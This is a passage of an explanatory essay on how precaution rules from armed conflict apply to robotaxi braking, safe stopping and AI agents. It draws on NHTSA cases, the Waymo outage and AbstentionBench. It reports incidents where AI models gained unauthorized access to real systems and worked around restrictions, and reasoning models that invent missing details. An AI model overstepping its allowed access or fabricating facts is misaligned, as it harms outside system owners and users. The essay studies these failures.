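The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several cases of unnecessary braking. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) covered 258 vehicles from Zoox, a robotaxi developer. NHTSA found that hard braking by the software had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged in its recall notice that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". It had already corrected the software with an update.

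Automatic emergency braking on about 250,000 Daimler trucks may have caused similar problems. The regulator NHTSA counted 347 reports of possible false activations, 24 of them involving a crash, and stepped up its investigation (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The same truck models had significantly fewer complaints when fitted with another company's braking system. Some false braking therefore seems avoidable, although the comparison does not show whether the other system misses more real obstacles.

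A much larger investigation, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), ended differently. It covered 695,000 Teslas and about 25,900 reported incidents, but NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect. In a car with nobody at the wheel, no one could have overridden the braking that way.

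The danger of caution thus depends on how hard the car brakes and who is behind it. Suppose that *h* is the probability that a shape ahead is a pedestrian, with the following invented losses:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Continue | 50*h* |
| Slow gently | 0.1 + 10*h* |
| Brake hard | 1 |

The car should continue if *h* is below 0.0025, slow gently between 0.0025 and 0.09, and brake hard above 0.09. Slowing gently resembles the munition's second pass, because it gains time at a small expected loss. But if a cyclist is close behind and hard braking has an expected loss of 5, the car should not brake hard until *h* reaches 0.49.

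Neither the pedestrian nor the cyclist agreed to the risk. The doubt rule would sensibly have the car treat the shape as a person, but it cannot determine how hard to brake, because that decision shifts danger from one protected person to another.

### A safe place to stop

A car that cannot continue its journey should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. BSI, Britain's national standards body, defines this in *Minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. How the car stops depends on the setting. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

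The law professor Bryant Walker Smith distinguished two versions of this idea in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The attainable condition is the best stop the car can manage with whatever is wrong with it. The expected condition is the stop it should manage given the road and its mechanical state, ignoring any limits of the driving software.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets both standards, since no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the software can do, but the car is still expected to reach the shoulder, so the system has failed. Without this distinction, a manufacturer could build a car that always stops in its lane and call every such stop a minimal risk condition.

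Smith's distinction closes a loophole like the one in the cancellation duty. A military can shorten that duty by buying weapons it cannot call back. Under an expected standard for munitions, the test would be what a reasonably designed weapon could have done.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why it matters where an autonomous vehicle stops. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests piled up and the delays added to the congestion. The company paused its service and later changed the software so that cars would cross such junctions "more decisively".

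In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that robotaxis appeared to have stopped in intersections and live traffic lanes, with some blocking others. He speculated that the company might have lacked a good system for sorting requests when there were too many. Queueing calculations like those for the munition's operator assume that requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes a whole fleet uncertain at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

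Regulators are writing rules about both stopping and excessive caution. The new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and to monitor them after deployment (UN News, 2026). The draft regulation arrived on 28 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and will count as adopted after six months unless states block it.

The rules specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not where, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which lists stopping in the lane as one possible outcome. In April the engineering association SAE proposed revising an annex to the rules. SAE argued, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report stopping in one. Smith's expected condition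 would fill these gaps.

The draft also prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, so a manufacturer whose cars stop too readily could breach it. Under the British guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), ordinary behaviour such as slowing for a traffic light does not count as such disruption. Article 57 has no equivalent prohibition, so a commander who spares every doubtful launcher may lose a battle but does not breach the duty to take precautions.

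### Agents that can delete things

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or changing files. It is often more like the munition than a car is, because holding back rarely hurts anyone. For example, an agent that holds off on deleting a folder can usually delete it later.

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old files. Deleting a folder that someone still needs would destroy work worth 100 units, and asking the user would take up time worth 1 unit. If the user always knows the answer, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 1% chance that someone needs the folder. If an automatic backup reduces the loss from a mistake to 2 units, the agent should ask only when the chance is above 50%. Making an action reversible can therefore do more good than adjusting a threshold, but designers of munitions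 cannot make a strike reversible.

Asking the user is a small burden only when questions are rare. An agent that takes 400 steps and asks for approval on 5% of them will interrupt its user 20 times, and the user may soon approve requests without reading them. It makes sense for the agent to ask only about steps that are irreversible or affect other people.

The user can accept a risk to their own files but cannot accept one on behalf of a stranger. The equivalent of the doubt rule would be to presume that an outside system is off limits unless there is evidence that its owner has given permission. The user's instruction is not enough, because the user may be mistaken about what they are entitled to change.

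Recent incidents suggest that agents do not reliably behave this way. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that models from the AI company Anthropic had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model stopped after finding that a system was unrelated to its task, so at least one model had the evidence it needed to stop.

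In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents, in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

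If the restriction was already a clear sign to stop, a threshold for doubt would not have prevented most of those actions. They are closer to breaches of the cancellation duty than of the doubt rule. Anthropic's response resembles the ICRC's proposed limits on where autonomous weapons may operate, since it reduces what the system can reach and so relies less on the system's decision to hold back.

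### Questions without answers

Before an agent can ask for missing information, it must recognize that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 20 language models, using more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. In one example, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, but it isn't told the dog's weight. The researchers made other questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

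They measured how often each model declined to give a definite answer when it should have. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. They also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were trained from. The reasoning versions were better at solving problems but 24% worse, on average, at declining the unanswerable ones. They often invented the missing information. Sometimes their intermediate steps expressed uncertainty but their final answer did not.

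Letting one reasoning model write more before answering improved its accuracy, but its rate of declining to answer stayed the same or fell. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that training that rewards correct answers was partly responsible. Under Chow's rule, this could happen because if a wrong answer and no answer both earn no reward, a guess can only help, so the training gives the model no incentive to decline.

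The figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, and do not describe current systems. A program classified whether each response counted as declining, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 88% of the time. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models often failed to decline unsolvable problems, even though their internal workings contained information about whether a problem was solvable. It proposed a method to make them decline more often. If models already have this information, developers may be able to improve abstention without first making them more knowledgeable.

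Adding an instruction that described when to decline also helped in the AbstentionBench tests, without causing many unnecessary refusals. This is an easy improvement for a chatbot but a weaker safeguard for an agent, because inventing a missing detail is worse when the system then acts on it. An agent told to "delete the old version" may guess which version the user meant and delete the wrong one.

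### What other systems can borrow

The presumption in favour of third parties transfers best to software agents, since leaving a stranger's system alone rarely harms the stranger. Part of it also suits cars, which can treat a doubtful shape as a person as long as the software also accounts for the risk to people behind. It is less useful in medicine, where either kind of error would harm the patient, who can have a say in which to risk.

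The duty to keep checking applies more widely. A driver's view of the road changes every second, and an agent's permission can lapse during a long task. If an agent confirms on Monday that nobody needs a database, that is poor evidence that nobody needs it on Thursday. The agent should check again just before deleting it, as the munition should before it dives.

A duty to stop needs more adaptation, because stopping halfway can itself cause harm. An agent that halts after taking money from one account and before paying it into another leaves the customer worse off. Its designers need to give it a safe way to stop, such as completing or reversing the transfer before it pauses to ask.

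The law of armed conflict lets attackers consider military advantage, a gain to their own side, when deciding how much doubt to accept about a stranger. A rule for systems that are not weapons should not include this allowance. A hospital can weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks because both mainly concern the same patient, and road regulators can weigh the public benefits of transport. A company's profit or a user's deadline is a much poorer reason to endanger someone who receives none of the benefit.

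Copying Schmitt and Schauss's inequality into an agent would also be dangerous in practice, because an agent that estimates the value of its own task could override almost any doubt by rating the task as important. Suppose wrongly changing a stranger's system does 20 units of harm. If the agent's task is worth 5 units, the agent must be at least 80% sure that it has permission. If the task is worth 95, the threshold falls to about 17%, although the evidence of permission is the same. It may be right to act without permission in some emergencies, but an agent that can ask should leave that decision to a person who can be held responsible for it.
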